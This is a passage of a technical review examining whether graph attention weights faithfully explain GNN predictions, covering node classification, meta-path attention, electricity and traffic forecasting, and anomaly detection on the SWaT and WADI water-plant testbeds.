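| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
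| Average over layers | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gradients | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GraphMask | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GAtt ranks first on Infection for both networks and never ranks below third. FastDnX does slightly better than GAtt on BA-Shapes, but is close to random on Infection with GATv2. These results address the earlier comparison on BA-Shapes, since the same attention weights score 0.80 when averaged and 0.96 when GAtt combines them.

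However, the planted answers favour methods that give nearby edges high scores. Shin and colleagues noticed that on BA-Shapes GAtt strongly emphasises the edges closest to the target, even within the house. Infection is a stricter test because only one short path is correct, although that path also ends at the target. On Infection, the three-layer GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, against 92.7% for the GAT, but GAtt's AUC was lower on GATv2 (0.86) than on the GAT (1.00). Most of the post-hoc methods also did worse on GATv2, so the cause may be how that network solves the task and not its attention weights alone.

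GAtt is also fast. For 10,000 nodes of the Arxiv network, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for gradients, more than 8 hours for GNNExplainer and almost 15 hours for PGExplainer.

Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based GNNs are "indeed highly explainable" when GAtt combines the weights. Their results support this much more strongly for single-head GATs than for other designs. GAtt's correlation on Cora was only 0.12 to 0.17 with SuperGAT, a third type of graph attention. They leave open how the design of the attention mechanism affects GAtt, and they did not study graph transformers.

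### Attention over types of connection

Some networks also apply attention at a coarser level. In a graph with several node types, a meta-path is a sequence of types that defines one kind of connection. Two researchers can be connected because they wrote a paper together (author, paper, author) or because they published at the same conference (author, paper, conference, paper, author). HAN, one such network, first uses GAT layers to combine each node's neighbours separately for each meta-path. It then merges the results with a second set of attention weights, one per meta-path. People read these weights as showing which kind of connection matters.

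Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, tested that reading on three datasets with two meta-paths each: ACM (research papers), DBLP (authors) and IMDB (films). They also tested HAN-GCN, which replaces the GAT layers with graph convolutions and so keeps only the attention between meta-paths. They trained each network 100 times from different random seeds. After each run, they measured a meta-path's importance by adding up the sizes of the gradients for all the nodes it brings in, scaling the totals for the two meta-paths to sum to 1, and averaging over the test nodes. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a meta-path's attention weight and its importance across the 100 runs.

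| Network | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| HAN-GCN | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Attention agreed with gradients most closely on IMDB and moderately on ACM. For HAN on DBLP, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.43). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to HAN's two levels of attention. The GAT layers can select useful neighbours within a meta-path, so the network may perform well even when the second level gives that meta-path a small weight. HAN-GCN has no inner attention to select neighbours, and its correlation on DBLP was 0.60. The explanation fits the results on DBLP and IMDB, but removing the inner attention did not improve the correlation on ACM.

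Jiang and colleagues say their measure captures "consistency, not necessarily correctness". Suppose three runs give one of two meta-paths attention weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while its importance is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation is 1, even though the less important meta-path gets more attention in every run. Random variation could also hide a real agreement if all the runs produced nearly the same weights and importances.

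The gradients are also an imperfect reference. HAN multiplies each meta-path's result by its attention weight before adding the results, so the gradient for a meta-path's inputs contains that weight as a factor. Some agreement between attention and gradients is therefore built in, which makes its absence on DBLP more striking. The two did agree for HAN-GCN on DBLP, but there the gradients were hardly better than chance at finding important nodes. Deleting the nodes they marked gave a Fid⁺ of 7.2, compared with 6.4 for random nodes.

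Jiang and colleagues also set the meta-path weights by hand. On ACM and DBLP, putting all the weight on the better meta-path worked almost as well as the trained network, while putting it all on the other one did much worse. On IMDB, HAN-GCN had learned to put nearly all its weight on one meta-path, but equal weights gave better predictions. The researchers treat this as a failure of attention because the network overlooked useful data. But the learned weights may still have accurately shown which meta-path the network relied on.

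## Does attention identify the nodes that drive a forecast?

The tests of attention by Shin and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues used networks that classify nodes. A forecasting network takes many past time steps as input and predicts a number instead of a class, usually one number for each of many future time steps. Both differences change what an explanation has to preserve and what a weight on a node can show.

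### From a class to a number

GNNExplainer looks for a small mask that keeps the probability of the predicted class high. A forecast has no such probability, so the mask has to preserve the number itself. The simplest adaptation replaces the log-probability with a squared difference:

$$\min_M\ \big(F(A_c) - F(A_c \odot \sigma(M))\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{e} \sigma(M_e)$$

Here $F(A_c)$ is the forecast with all edges at full strength, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the mask. This objective is stricter than the one for classification. In the averaging network, deleting the edge between tank and outlet changes the forecast by 0.92 but leaves the label "high" unchanged, so the edge is needed to explain the number but not the label.

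The mask also depends on the units. If engineers record the level in centimetres instead of metres, the squared difference grows 10,000-fold while the size penalty stays the same, so the mask keeps more edges. Dividing the difference by an error the engineers would tolerate removes this problem. The mask can still miss edges whose effects cancel. If the pipe raises a forecast by 2 and the outlet lowers it by 2, dropping both leaves the forecast unchanged, although the network used both.

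The recent paper *Auto-Configured Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Site Pollution Prediction* uses GNNExplainer and PGExplainer for numerical outputs, but their masks show only that part of a graph matters, not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. To show direction, *MEGAN* (2022) proposes a graph attention network with several explanation channels. Attention weights also lack direction, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values give signed scores.

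### Many lags, and attention over time

*GraphToolbox* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) presents software for comparing graph forecasters and tests it on French electricity demand. The networks read 48 half-hourly lags (past readings used as inputs) for each region, along with weather and calendar data, and forecast the next 48 half-hours. Each region's message combines all of these inputs, so the attention weight on a region can't show whether its recent demand or its temperature mattered.

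Scoring every input separately is not much better, because neighbouring lags are nearly identical. Campagne and colleagues show this with an additive network, which sums one term for each group of inputs. It forecasts net load, which is demand minus wind and solar production. Over the test year, the wind term had a standard deviation of 2.6 GW, while the effect of changing any single wind value in one region had a standard deviation of less than 14 MW. An operator who saw only the individual scores could conclude that wind hardly mattered. The last two hours of past net load had larger individual effects, up to 320 MW. This network was less accurate than all the ordinary graph networks in the comparison, so its terms show how such effects can spread over many inputs, but not how the better networks work.

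Seasonal patterns create the same redundancy between distant times. Demand at eight this morning resembles demand at eight yesterday and at eight a week ago, so a network can rely on any of them. Some forecasting networks also compute attention over time, with a weight $\beta_k$ for the representation from *k* steps ago:

$$z_t = \sum_{k} \beta_k\, h_{t-k}, \qquad \sum_k \beta_k = 1$$

If yesterday's and last week's representations are equal, moving weight from one to the other leaves $z_t$ unchanged, as with the two redundant gauges. If a recurrent network produces the representations, each one also contains information from earlier steps, so a large weight on yesterday may reflect something that happened last week. Jain and Wallace suspected the same mixing problem in text models. The experiments below test only the weights on nodes.

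### A regression task with a known answer

An earlier experiment by Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, tested attention where the relevant node was known. The motivation was traffic, where a car's next move may depend on one particular vehicle nearby. Their graph has a central node and two outer nodes, each with a single random value. The relevant outer node *j* is the one with the larger $\sin(x_j - x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the central node's value, and the network must predict the difference $x_j - x_i$. They trained the network only on this prediction, without labels showing which node was relevant.

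In the easy version, all values lie between 0 and π/2. The sine rises over this range, so the outer node with the larger value is relevant whatever the central value is. In the harder version, the values go up to π, and the central value determines which outer node is relevant. If the outer values are 1.5 and 3.0, the first node is relevant for a central value of 0.2 and the second for a central value of 1.2.

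GATv2 gave the relevant node the largest weight in 100% of the easy cases and in 49.7% of the harder ones, which is no better than guessing between the two outer nodes. Brody and colleagues proved that GATv2 can rank neighbours differently for different receivers, but it did not learn to do so in this task. Neumeier and colleagues trace the failure to LeakyReLU. When its inputs for all of a receiver's neighbours fall on the same side of zero, the receiver's term cancels in the softmax, so the receiver's learned weights do not affect the output and receive no gradient during training.

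Their fixes support this explanation. Giving the central node its own transformation, outside the attention, made the predictions more accurate but left the share of correct choices at 49.7%. Also replacing LeakyReLU with a smooth function, so that the slope differs between neighbours, raised that share to 98.2%.

Even where GATv2 ranked the nodes correctly, its weights were a poor measure of how much each node mattered. In the easy task only one outer node mattered, so a perfectly selective network would give it a weight of 1, yet GATv2 generally gave it much less. Neumeier and colleagues conclude that a high attention score can suggest relevance but does not reliably indicate it. However, their test compares attention with the node that the task requires, which may not be the node that the network used. GATv2 predicted poorly in the harder task, so its misplaced weights may have matched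 the nodes it used quite well.

### French regions on a nearly complete graph

In real demand data, the nodes that drive a forecast aren't known in advance, so Campagne and colleagues compared attention with occlusion in networks trained on electricity load in 12 French regions. The networks had two layers and one attention head. The first graph connects regions whose demand curves have similar shapes, which links every pair except Grand Est and Nouvelle-Aquitaine. Each of the other ten regions therefore receives messages from all 12, including itself.

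On each day of the test year, the GAT gave these ten regions the same 12 weights, to within 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Static attention guarantees only that regions rank their neighbours in the same order, but here the weights were also identical because the receiver's term cancelled in the softmax. A map of this attention would have 120 arrows into the ten regions but only 12 different weights. The arrow from Brittany to Normandy would have the same weight as the arrow from Brittany to Provence, so it could not show anything specific to Normandy.

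GATv2 did little better. Campagne and colleagues measured how far each weight departed from an equal share:

$$d_i\, \alpha_{ij} - 1$$

where $d_i$ is the number of inputs of region *i*, including itself. With 12 inputs, an equal share is 0.083, so a weight of 0.10 gives a deviation of 0.2. The identity of the sender explained 94% of the variance in these deviations. The untrained receiver weights that Neumeier and colleagues found could be the reason, although they expect that problem mainly in small, sparse graphs. It is also possible that the same regions are informative everywhere, in which case the network had no need for separate rankings.

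Campagne and colleagues then added the similarity of each pair of regions as an input to the attention mechanism. The weights differed from pair to pair but largely followed the similarities, with rank correlations of 0.85 for GAT and 0.81 for GATv2. The forecasts did not improve. A map of these weights would look much more convincing, since similar regions would appear to help predict each other, but most of that pattern was already in the graph the researchers supplied.

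### French regions on a sparse map

The second graph links only 14 pairs of nearby regions, so most regions have different neighbours. Campagne and colleagues trained GATv2 on this graph with three different random seeds. They computed an occlusion score, which they call influence, by replacing one region's inputs with their averages over the test year and recording the mean absolute change in another region's forecast.

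Replacing a region's own inputs changed its forecast by 662 MW, compared with 27 to 146 MW for a neighbour's inputs and about 10 MW for those of a region two edges away. The arrows on an attention map therefore show the smaller part of what drives these forecasts. The weight that a region gives itself would not capture the 662 MW either, because the network also has skip connections.

Among neighbours, attention did contain information about influence. Four regions have only one neighbour, whose attention share is always 1, so that leaves 24 directed edges to compare.

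| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention and influence, whole year | 0.69 |
| Attention and influence, winter | 0.26 |
| Attention and influence, summer | 0.81 |
| Attention in one training and another | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Influence in one training and another | 0.03 to 0.89 |

A correlation of 0.69 means that neighbours with more attention tended to have more influence over the year. The researchers compared shares that add up to 1 within each region, so only 16 of the 24 values can vary freely, and the evidence is weaker than 24 independent values would provide. In a region with two neighbours, for example, the first share determines the second. The agreement also nearly disappears in winter, so an operator who trusted the map because of the annual figure would be relying on it in the season when it was least informative.

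Occlusion is an imperfect reference here. Replacing a region's inputs on a January day with their yearly average creates a mild region among cold ones, a combination that probably never occurred in the training data. Nearby regions also have similar weather, so replacing one at a time can miss a neighbour's influence when the others provide much the same information.

The last two rows of the table show the most serious problem with reading attention weights. Each new training produced almost the same attention ranking, but the influence rankings of two trainings could be almost unrelated. In that case, attention must be a poor guide to influence in at least one of the two networks, because nearly identical rankings can't both closely match unrelated ones. Stable attention weights across trainings therefore don't show that the network uses its neighbours in the same way each time. The correlations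 of 0.69, 0.26 and 0.81 also compare averages over the three trainings, whereas an operator works with a single network.

Campagne and colleagues trained these networks for diagnosis and kept them out of their benchmark. The networks' errors for national demand ranged from 1,100 to 1,238 MW, compared with 923 MW for the benchmarked GAT and 881 MW for GATv2. More accurate networks might use attention differently. When the researchers used an automatic search to choose the graph for GAT, the selected graph had no edges between regions, and the error on the test year fell from 923 to 896 MW. That network has no attention map to interpret, because each region's attention weight is entirely on itself.

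### Attention that changes with the seasons

In an earlier paper, *Plugging Attention into Power Grids*, the same group (Campagne, Zehavi and colleagues, 2025) projected the attention matrices of a GAT trained on the French data onto two dimensions. The matrices clustered by season. The researchers suggest that attention implicitly captures physical conditions such as temperature and daylight, though they do not treat the weights as proof of causal influence.

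The clusters are weak evidence about which regions drive a forecast. A GAT computes its attention weights from the regions' inputs, which here included temperature and the time of year, so even an untrained GAT with random parameters could produce weights that change with the seasons. Comparing the clusters with those of an untrained network would show how much of the pattern came from training.

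Their experiments on synthetic data are more informative because they knew how the nodes were connected. They generated noisy series **X** and trained the network to output **AX**, where the coupling matrix **A** determines how much each node's input affects each output. With a fixed **A**, the average attention matrix did not resemble **A**, and they found no obvious transformation between the two. This is not very surprising, because attention weights can't be negative, and a GAT computes them from the nodes' current values, so it has no direct way to store a fixed list of which nodes affect which.

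In a second experiment, the data switched at random between two coupling matrices, and an extra input indicated which one was active. The attention matrices now formed two separate clusters, one for each coupling. In the last layer, this happened even when identifying the active coupling required combining two inputs that were uninformative on their own. Attention could therefore help an engineer notice that a system has switched to a different operating mode, even if it doesn't show which nodes matter in that mode.

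### Topologies learned for traffic forecasts

A network can also learn the connections directly. Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, replace the attention scores of a GAT with a matrix **I** that has one trainable number for every pair of nodes. They average it with its transpose to make it symmetric, normalise it, and apply a softmax to each row. The update of node *i* is

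$$z_i = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} I_{ij}\, W x_j\Big)$$

where ELU is a nonlinear function similar to LeakyReLU. A recurrent network then processes the results over time. The model, InterGAT-GRU, ignores the road map, so any road can inform any other.

Alisetti and colleagues' method had a mean error of 2.86 on 15-minute forecasts of taxi speeds on 156 roads in Shenzhen, compared with 4.61 for a GAT combined with the same kind of recurrent network. On 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles, the error fell from 7.03 to 3.78. They also compared the learned matrix with communities, which are groups of closely connected roads on the map. In one attention head, the average value within communities was more than four times the average between them. The difference was smaller in the other heads.

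They present the matrix as interpretable, but its match with communities only makes it plausible and doesn't show that it is faithful to how the model forecasts. The matrix is also the same for every forecast, so it could only be a global explanation. Its symmetry is another limitation, because a traffic jam may affect the roads behind it more than those ahead. The softmax removes some of that symmetry because it scales each row separately.

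Alisetti and colleagues report that 50% to 70% of the matrix's entries end up close to zero. Elsewhere they say the matrix can contain negative values, which is possible only before the softmax. If the sparsity figure also describes the matrix before the softmax, the entries near zero are not missing connections, because the softmax gives them a positive weight. An engineer should therefore read the weights after the softmax and check them by deleting connections and measuring the change in the forecast.

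### Does the graph matter at all?

InterGAT-GRU's lower error doesn't prove that the learned connections are what helped. A forecasting network with a graph usually differs from one without a graph in several ways at once, and Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, separate them by training four models:

- a separate network for each node, which sees only that node's data
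- one network shared by all nodes, which still sees only one node's data at a time
- a GNN with its edges removed
- the same GNN with its edges

Going from the first model to the second measures the benefit of learning from all nodes together. The next step changes the architecture, and only the last step adds neighbours. If *E* is the average error per node, the total gain splits into three parts:

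$$E_{\text{separate}} - E_{\text{GNN}} = (E_{\text{separate}} - E_{\text{shared}}) + (E_{\text{shared}} - E_{\text{no edges}}) + (E_{\text{no edges}} - E_{\text{GNN}})$$

They applied this to 500 local electricity feeders in the UK and 319 electricity customers from a public dataset, deliberately keeping the training records short. An error of 1 is about one standard deviation of the training data.

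| Reduction in error from | UK feeders, 30 hours | UK feeders, 10 days | Customers, 11 days | Customers, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one network | 0.1435 | 0.0943 | 0.0226 | 0.0006 |
| Changing the architecture | 0.0180 | 0.0072 | −0.0023 | −0.0028 |
| Adding the edges | 0.0086 | 0.0196 | 0.0051 | 0.0046 |
| Total | 0.1702 | 0.1211 | 0.0255 | 0.0024 |

On the UK feeders, sharing accounted for 84% of the gain with 30 hours of data and 78% with ten days, while the edges accounted for 5% and 16%. These figures use separate networks as the baseline, which was weak because the networks overfitted their short records. Against a simpler linear model for each feeder, sharing still accounted for 63% of the gain with 30 hours and 71% with ten days. For the customers, the gain from the edges was not consistently distinguishable from zero once the researchers allowed for differences between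 random seeds.

They also rewired the graph at random, so that each node kept the same number of neighbours but not the same ones. On the UK feeders, this removed 52% of the gain from the edges with 30 hours of data and 93% with ten days. Averaged over ten different rewirings of the 30-hour graph, the whole gain disappeared. The edges' contribution was small, but it depended on having the right neighbours.

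The results for the French regions are similar. For *GraphToolbox*, Campagne and colleagues retrained ten types of GNN with and without edges. The edges lowered the error of eight types. The median reduction across all ten was 23 MW, from errors of around 950 to 1,000 MW. In the diagnostic study's tuned benchmark, no single GNN beat a gradient-boosted model, a collection of decision trees that used only one region's data at a time.

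Neighbours can be much more useful when a node's own measurements are poor. In a simulation, the researchers gave each node a noisy temperature reading and made the true temperatures of nearby nodes similar. A GNN could average out the noise and clearly beat the networks that didn't use neighbours. When the researchers removed the noise, the version without edges did just as well. A plant with unreliable gauges might therefore gain more from a graph than the French regions did.

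The same controls would clarify the results for InterGAT-GRU. Adding the road map to its standard attention baseline barely changed the error, from 4.61 to 4.59, but giving the map's connections trainable weights reduced it to 3.06. These weights also give each road its own parameters, and Campagne and colleagues cite earlier work in which a plain network rivaled graph forecasters once it had a learned identity for each node. Part of the improvement could therefore come from identifying which road a reading belongs to rather than from using other roads' data.

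A trained GNN may rely on its edges even if they improve accuracy only slightly, just as it may rely on learned attention weights that do little better than equal ones. Occlusion on the GNN in use can detect whether a forecast relies on other nodes, and the four-model comparison shows whether that reliance is necessary. If the version without edges is just as accurate, engineers can use it instead, so that other nodes' readings can't affect the tank's forecast.

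## Does attention help operators find the source of an alarm?

An operator who gets an alarm has to decide which device to inspect first. Anomaly detectors built on graph attention rank the sensors by residual and map the attention weights around the top-ranked sensors. Papers usually present the ranking and the map as one explanation, so readers can easily credit attention with information the residuals already provided.

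### The Graph Deviation Network

Deng and Hooi (2021) proposed the Graph Deviation Network (GDN) in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, and several later detectors build on it. They tested it on SWaT and WADI, two water-system testbeds in Singapore. SWaT is a small working treatment plant with six stages, and its records cover 51 sensors and actuators. WADI is a distribution network with 127 sensors and actuators. The training data come from two weeks of normal operation. Over the following days, operators attacked the systems and logged the attacks, so the cause of each anomaly is known. GDN receives one reading per sensor every ten seconds and forecasts the next reading from the last five.

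GDN doesn't need a map of the plant. It gives each sensor *i* an embedding $v_i$, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts until it describes how the sensor behaves. It then compares embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$e_{ji} = \frac{v_i^{\top} v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert\, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

Each sensor receives messages only from the *k* sensors with the most similar embeddings, where *k* is 15 for SWaT and 30 for WADI. Suppose the tank level sensor has a similarity of 0.9 to the pipe flow sensor, 0.7 to the pump pressure sensor and 0.1 to the outlet flow sensor. With *k* = 2, it receives messages from the pipe flow and pump pressure sensors. An edge means that two sensors behave alike, but they may have no pipe between them.

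The attention scores are those of a GAT, except that each sensor's embedding is joined to its transformed readings $W x_i$:

$$g_i = v_i \,\Vert\, W x_i, \qquad \pi_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[g_i \,\Vert\, g_j]\big)$$

The rest of the layer works as in a GAT, and the weighted sum over the *k* neighbours and the sensor itself gives the sensor's new representation $z_i$. The score still splits into a term for the receiver and a term for the neighbour, so GDN has static attention. But GDN has only one attention layer, so each message contains data from a single sensor, which is the most favourable case for interpreting the weights.

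The forecast for all *N* sensors is

$$\hat{s} = f_\theta\big([v_1 \circ z_1,\ \ldots,\ v_N \circ z_N]\big)$$

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $f_\theta$ is an ordinary neural network. As Deng and Hooi write it, $f_\theta$ takes the lists of all sensors at once. The forecast for the tank could then draw on a sensor that isn't among the tank's neighbours and has no attention weight there. Applying $f_\theta$ to each sensor's list separately would close this route, so an engineer who wants to read the weights should check which version the software uses.

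When the real reading $s_i$ arrives, GDN computes the absolute residual and puts it on a common scale:

$$a_i(t) = \frac{|s_i(t) - \hat{s}_i(t)| - \tilde{\mu}_i}{\tilde{\sigma}_i}, \qquad A(t) = \max_i\, a_i(t)$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}_i$ is the median of the sensor's residuals and $\tilde{\sigma}_i$ is their interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the residuals. Suppose the tank's residual is 2.5, with a median of 0.3 and an interquartile range of 0.2. The pump's residual is 4, with a median of 2 and an interquartile range of 1. The tank scores 11 and the pump scores 2, so the tank determines the alarm score although the pump's residual is larger. GDN smooths *A*(*t*) over time and raises an alarm when it exceeds its highest value on held-out data.

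Attention makes GDN a better detector. When Deng and Hooi gave all neighbours equal weights, the F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.68 on SWaT and from 0.57 to 0.48 on WADI. This comparison measures how accurate the alarms are, not whether a large weight marks the source of a fault.

### A falsified flow meter

Deng and Hooi illustrate the explanations with one attack on WADI. The attackers fed a flow meter, 1_FIT_001_PV, false readings within its normal range. GDN gave its highest score to 1_MV_001_STATUS, which reports the position of the valve that controls this flow. The network had learned that flow and valve position rise together, so when the false flow reading rose, it forecast a rise at the valve. The valve didn't move, and the gap between forecast and reading set off the alarm.

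The residual thus led to the valve, which was healthy. Deng and Hooi then marked every sensor whose attention weight at the valve was above 0.1, including the falsified flow meter. The weights for the valve and its 30 neighbours sum to 1, so an equal share would be about 0.03, and at most nine sensors can have a weight above 0.1. Attention therefore cut the number of other sensors to check from 126 to nine or fewer, which could save an operator a lot of time. But Deng and Hooi mention that the valve and the flow meter are normally highly correlated, so a table of correlations or a piping diagram might have produced the same shortlist.

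Attention could not show which of the two devices was wrong. If the flow had really risen and the valve's status signal had frozen, the two devices would have sent the same readings as in the attack. If the other sensors' readings had also been the same, GDN would have computed the same forecast, residual and weights. Operators would need a third measurement, such as a tank level downstream, to tell the two cases apart.

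Occlusion would test the flow meter's part in the alarm more directly. An engineer could replace the meter's recent readings with those from before the attack and run the network again. If the forecast for the valve dropped back to the observed value, that would show the flow readings had pushed it up. Deng and Hooi inferred this from the timing of the two curves, which is reasonable for an attack whose cause is on record, but an operator facing a new alarm has no such record.

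### One attack under several graphs

In *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues (2026) compared GDN with other detectors in an open-source framework called GraGOD, including a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which uses no graph. For an attack on SWaT's flow meter FIT401, every model they examined, including the GRU, ranked FIT401 among the sensors with the highest anomaly scores. An operator could therefore have found the right area from the residuals alone.

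In SWaT, the letters in a device's name give its type and the first digit gives its stage, so FIT401 is a flow meter in stage 4. When Bello and colleagues gave GDN a graph based on the plant's layout, the highest score fell on FIT601, two stages away from the correct sensor, FIT401. The strongest attention edges were concentrated among the flow meters FIT401, FIT101 and FIT201. Bello and colleagues find this pattern coherent and physically meaningful because it directs the operator to a group of related sensors that includes FIT401.

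However, part of the pattern comes from the graph itself. Bello and colleagues linked two sensors if they measured similar properties or belonged to the same stage, so FIT601's neighbours were the other flow meters and the devices in stage 6. Even random weights over those neighbours would have highlighted some flow meters. With other graphs, attention spread to unrelated sensors.

An engineer can't use detection accuracy to choose between the maps either, because a detector can work almost as well with a map that makes no sense to the engineer as with one that does. Bello and colleagues scored the detectors with a measure that covers all alarm thresholds and tolerates slightly misplaced labels. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. GDN scored 0.85 with either the plant's layout or its own learned graph, and 0.83 with a random graph. The GRU scored 0.86.

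They report a clearer benefit of the graph in another anomaly, at the pressure sensor PIT501 in stage 5. The GRU's forecasts deteriorated for P203, a pump in stage 2, as well as for PIT501, which made the source harder to find. GDN's forecasts stayed stable elsewhere, so only PIT501 stood out. This benefit probably comes from the edges, which limit how far a bad reading can spread, and a network with equal attention weights might show it too. Both cases are single events that the researchers judged by eye.

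### Alarms from 41 attacks

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues examined many more alarms in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). Their detector, STA-GNN, applies attention first over each device's recent readings and then between devices. They trained it on SWaT's normal records from 2015 and ran it on the 41 attacks that followed.

STA-GNN averages the errors of all devices into one score $s_t$, where GDN takes the largest. It raises an alarm when the score jumps:

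$$c_t = \max(0,\ s_t - s_{t-1}) \ge q$$

The researchers set *q* so that about one normal reading in 1,000 exceeds it. With one reading every ten seconds, that is a false alarm roughly every three hours. For each alarm, STA-GNN lists the three devices with the largest errors and shows their attention edges with weights of at least 0.1.

One version of STA-GNN used the 51 physical signals. Another used network traffic, including part of the message content (the payload). Its nodes were nine network addresses, mostly those of the plant's controllers and workstations. Koistinen and colleagues compared each explanation with the plant's documentation and with published accounts of which devices affect which. They counted an attack as correctly located if the attackers had manipulated at least one of the three listed devices.

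| | Physical signals | Network traffic with payload |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that raised an alarm | 20 | 22 |
| Correctly located | 15 | 15 |
| Causal relations right or partly right, in the paper's summary | 12 | 14 |
| Marked right in the appendix | 8 | 7 |
| Marked partly right in the appendix | 12 | 7 |

The location counts reflect only the residuals, because attention isn't used to choose the three devices. For physical signals, 15 out of 20 is a good result, because three devices picked at random from 51 would include a given one only 6% of the time. For network traffic, three picked at random from nine would include a given one a third of the time. Even a correct answer identifies only a controller, which may run a dozen devices.

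Some of the correct locations came late. In five of the 15 physical cases, an attacked device first appeared among the three listed 10 to 80 seconds after the attack had ended, according to the alarm times in the appendix. In another case, the attackers switched off an ultraviolet unit, falsified a water-quality reading and kept a pump running. STA-GNN raised four alarms within about half a minute of the start, but none listed any of these devices. The fifth alarm listed the water-quality analyser, 20 seconds before the attack ended.

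The causal relations are the test of attention, but the paper reports inconsistent results for them. Its summary counts 12 of the 20 physical cases as right or partly right, while its appendix counts all 20, with eight right and 12 partly right. The summary may have counted only the partly right ones.

If all 20 passed, the standard was probably too easy to separate good maps from bad ones. Koistinen and colleagues accept a relation as partly right if it has the right devices but the wrong direction, skips a device in between, matches only the right part of the plant, or links a device in the attack to one that is merely related. Many random edges between 51 closely connected devices would meet one of these conditions. The researchers judged the maps themselves, knowing where each attack had taken place, and describe themselves as "non-experts in the system domain". A stricter test would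 have plant engineers judge a mix of real and shuffled maps without knowing which were which.

Three of the attacks in the appendix were on stage 1. One switched on a pump, one falsified a tank level and one switched off two pumps. In each case the first alarm listed FIT601, a flow meter in stage 6, and MV301, a valve in stage 3, but no device that the attackers had touched. Koistinen and colleagues interpret these alarms as disturbances that spread from stage 1 through the plant, and rate the relations as right for one attack and partly right for the other two.

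But both devices are connected with the backwash, a cleaning process that involves stages 3 and 6. The alarms may have been responses to an ordinary backwash that coincided with an attack. For the two pumps, the alarm came four seconds after the attack began, which leaves little time for a disturbance to cross the plant. Koistinen and colleagues suggest "sensitivity to normal process dynamics" as a reason for some alarms that involved MV303, another backwash valve, long after an attack had ended. Comparing the attention maps with those from backwashes on days without attacks would help to show whether the backwash triggered the alarms.

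### When a fault spreads

Koistinen and colleagues write that STA-GNN often misses the true source in a cascading failure, where one fault disturbs device after device. Their main example is an attack on DPIT301, which measures the pressure difference that triggers the backwash. False readings started the backwash repeatedly. Errors at other devices were larger, so the alarm started elsewhere.

The paper gives two detection delays for the attack on DPIT301. According to the main text, STA-GNN detected it after seven minutes. According to the appendix, the attack began at 13:10:10 and the alarm that listed DPIT301 came at 13:24:00, almost 14 minutes later and about two minutes before the attack ended. The longer delay is more credible because the appendix gives exact times. Another row of the appendix implies that there was also an alarm at 13:12:40. If so, the operator would have had an early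 warning but may have had to wait another 11 minutes for an alarm that listed DPIT301.

In this case the attention map contained useful information. FIT601, in stage 6, was among the devices with the largest errors, and strong edges linked stage 6 with stage 3. This matches earlier work, which found that an attack on DPIT301 in stage 3 makes the stage 6 backwash pumps P601 and P602 malfunction. An operator who looked only at stage 6 would have missed the connection to stage 3.

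Attention was less helpful in the longest attack, in which the attackers closed P302, a pump that feeds a tank in stage 4, for nine and a half hours. The first alarm came after 37 minutes and listed flow and pressure sensors in other stages. P302 became prominent in the attention map only later in the attack. Koistinen and colleagues explain that the plant's controllers had hidden the cause by compensating for the closed pump. They mark the location as wrong and the causal relations as right, so an operator could have had a map with the right causal relations and still not known for hours which pump had closed.

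Averaging the errors may make such cases more common. Each device's error counts for only 1/51 of STA-GNN's score, so a local fault has to be very large to cause a jump, while a moderate disturbance at 20 devices can cause one. GDN avoids this problem by using the largest error, but in the WADI case the largest error was at the wrong device.

### What a prior graph adds and removes

When STA-GNN learned attention from the data alone, Koistinen and colleagues often found strong edges between pumps or valves that behave alike but are far apart and have no causal connection. For example, two pumps that switch on at the same hour help to predict each other, so linking them can improve a network's forecasts.

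This problem led Lin and colleagues (2025) to build the plant's structure into their detector, PCGAT, which uses separate graphs for the physical process and the controllers. They argue that attention learned only from data may not match the real relations in a plant and can mislead operators, as Koistinen and colleagues report. They also object to graphs that connect every sensor to every other, because these take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret.

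Koistinen and colleagues tried a simple prior graph. It connects all devices within a stage and links neighbouring stages through the devices that join them. The prior enters the attention weights directly:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}\,T} + S_{\text{ctx}} + \lambda S_{\text{st}}\Big)$$

The first term is the usual attention score, computed from two learned transformations, *Q* and *K*, of the devices' representations. *T* and λ are learned numbers, and *d* is the length of a representation. $S_{\text{ctx}}$ measures how similarly two devices have behaved in the last minute or so, and $S_{\text{st}}$ holds the prior graph. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so if the prior raises an edge's score by 2, that edge gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of an otherwise equal edge.

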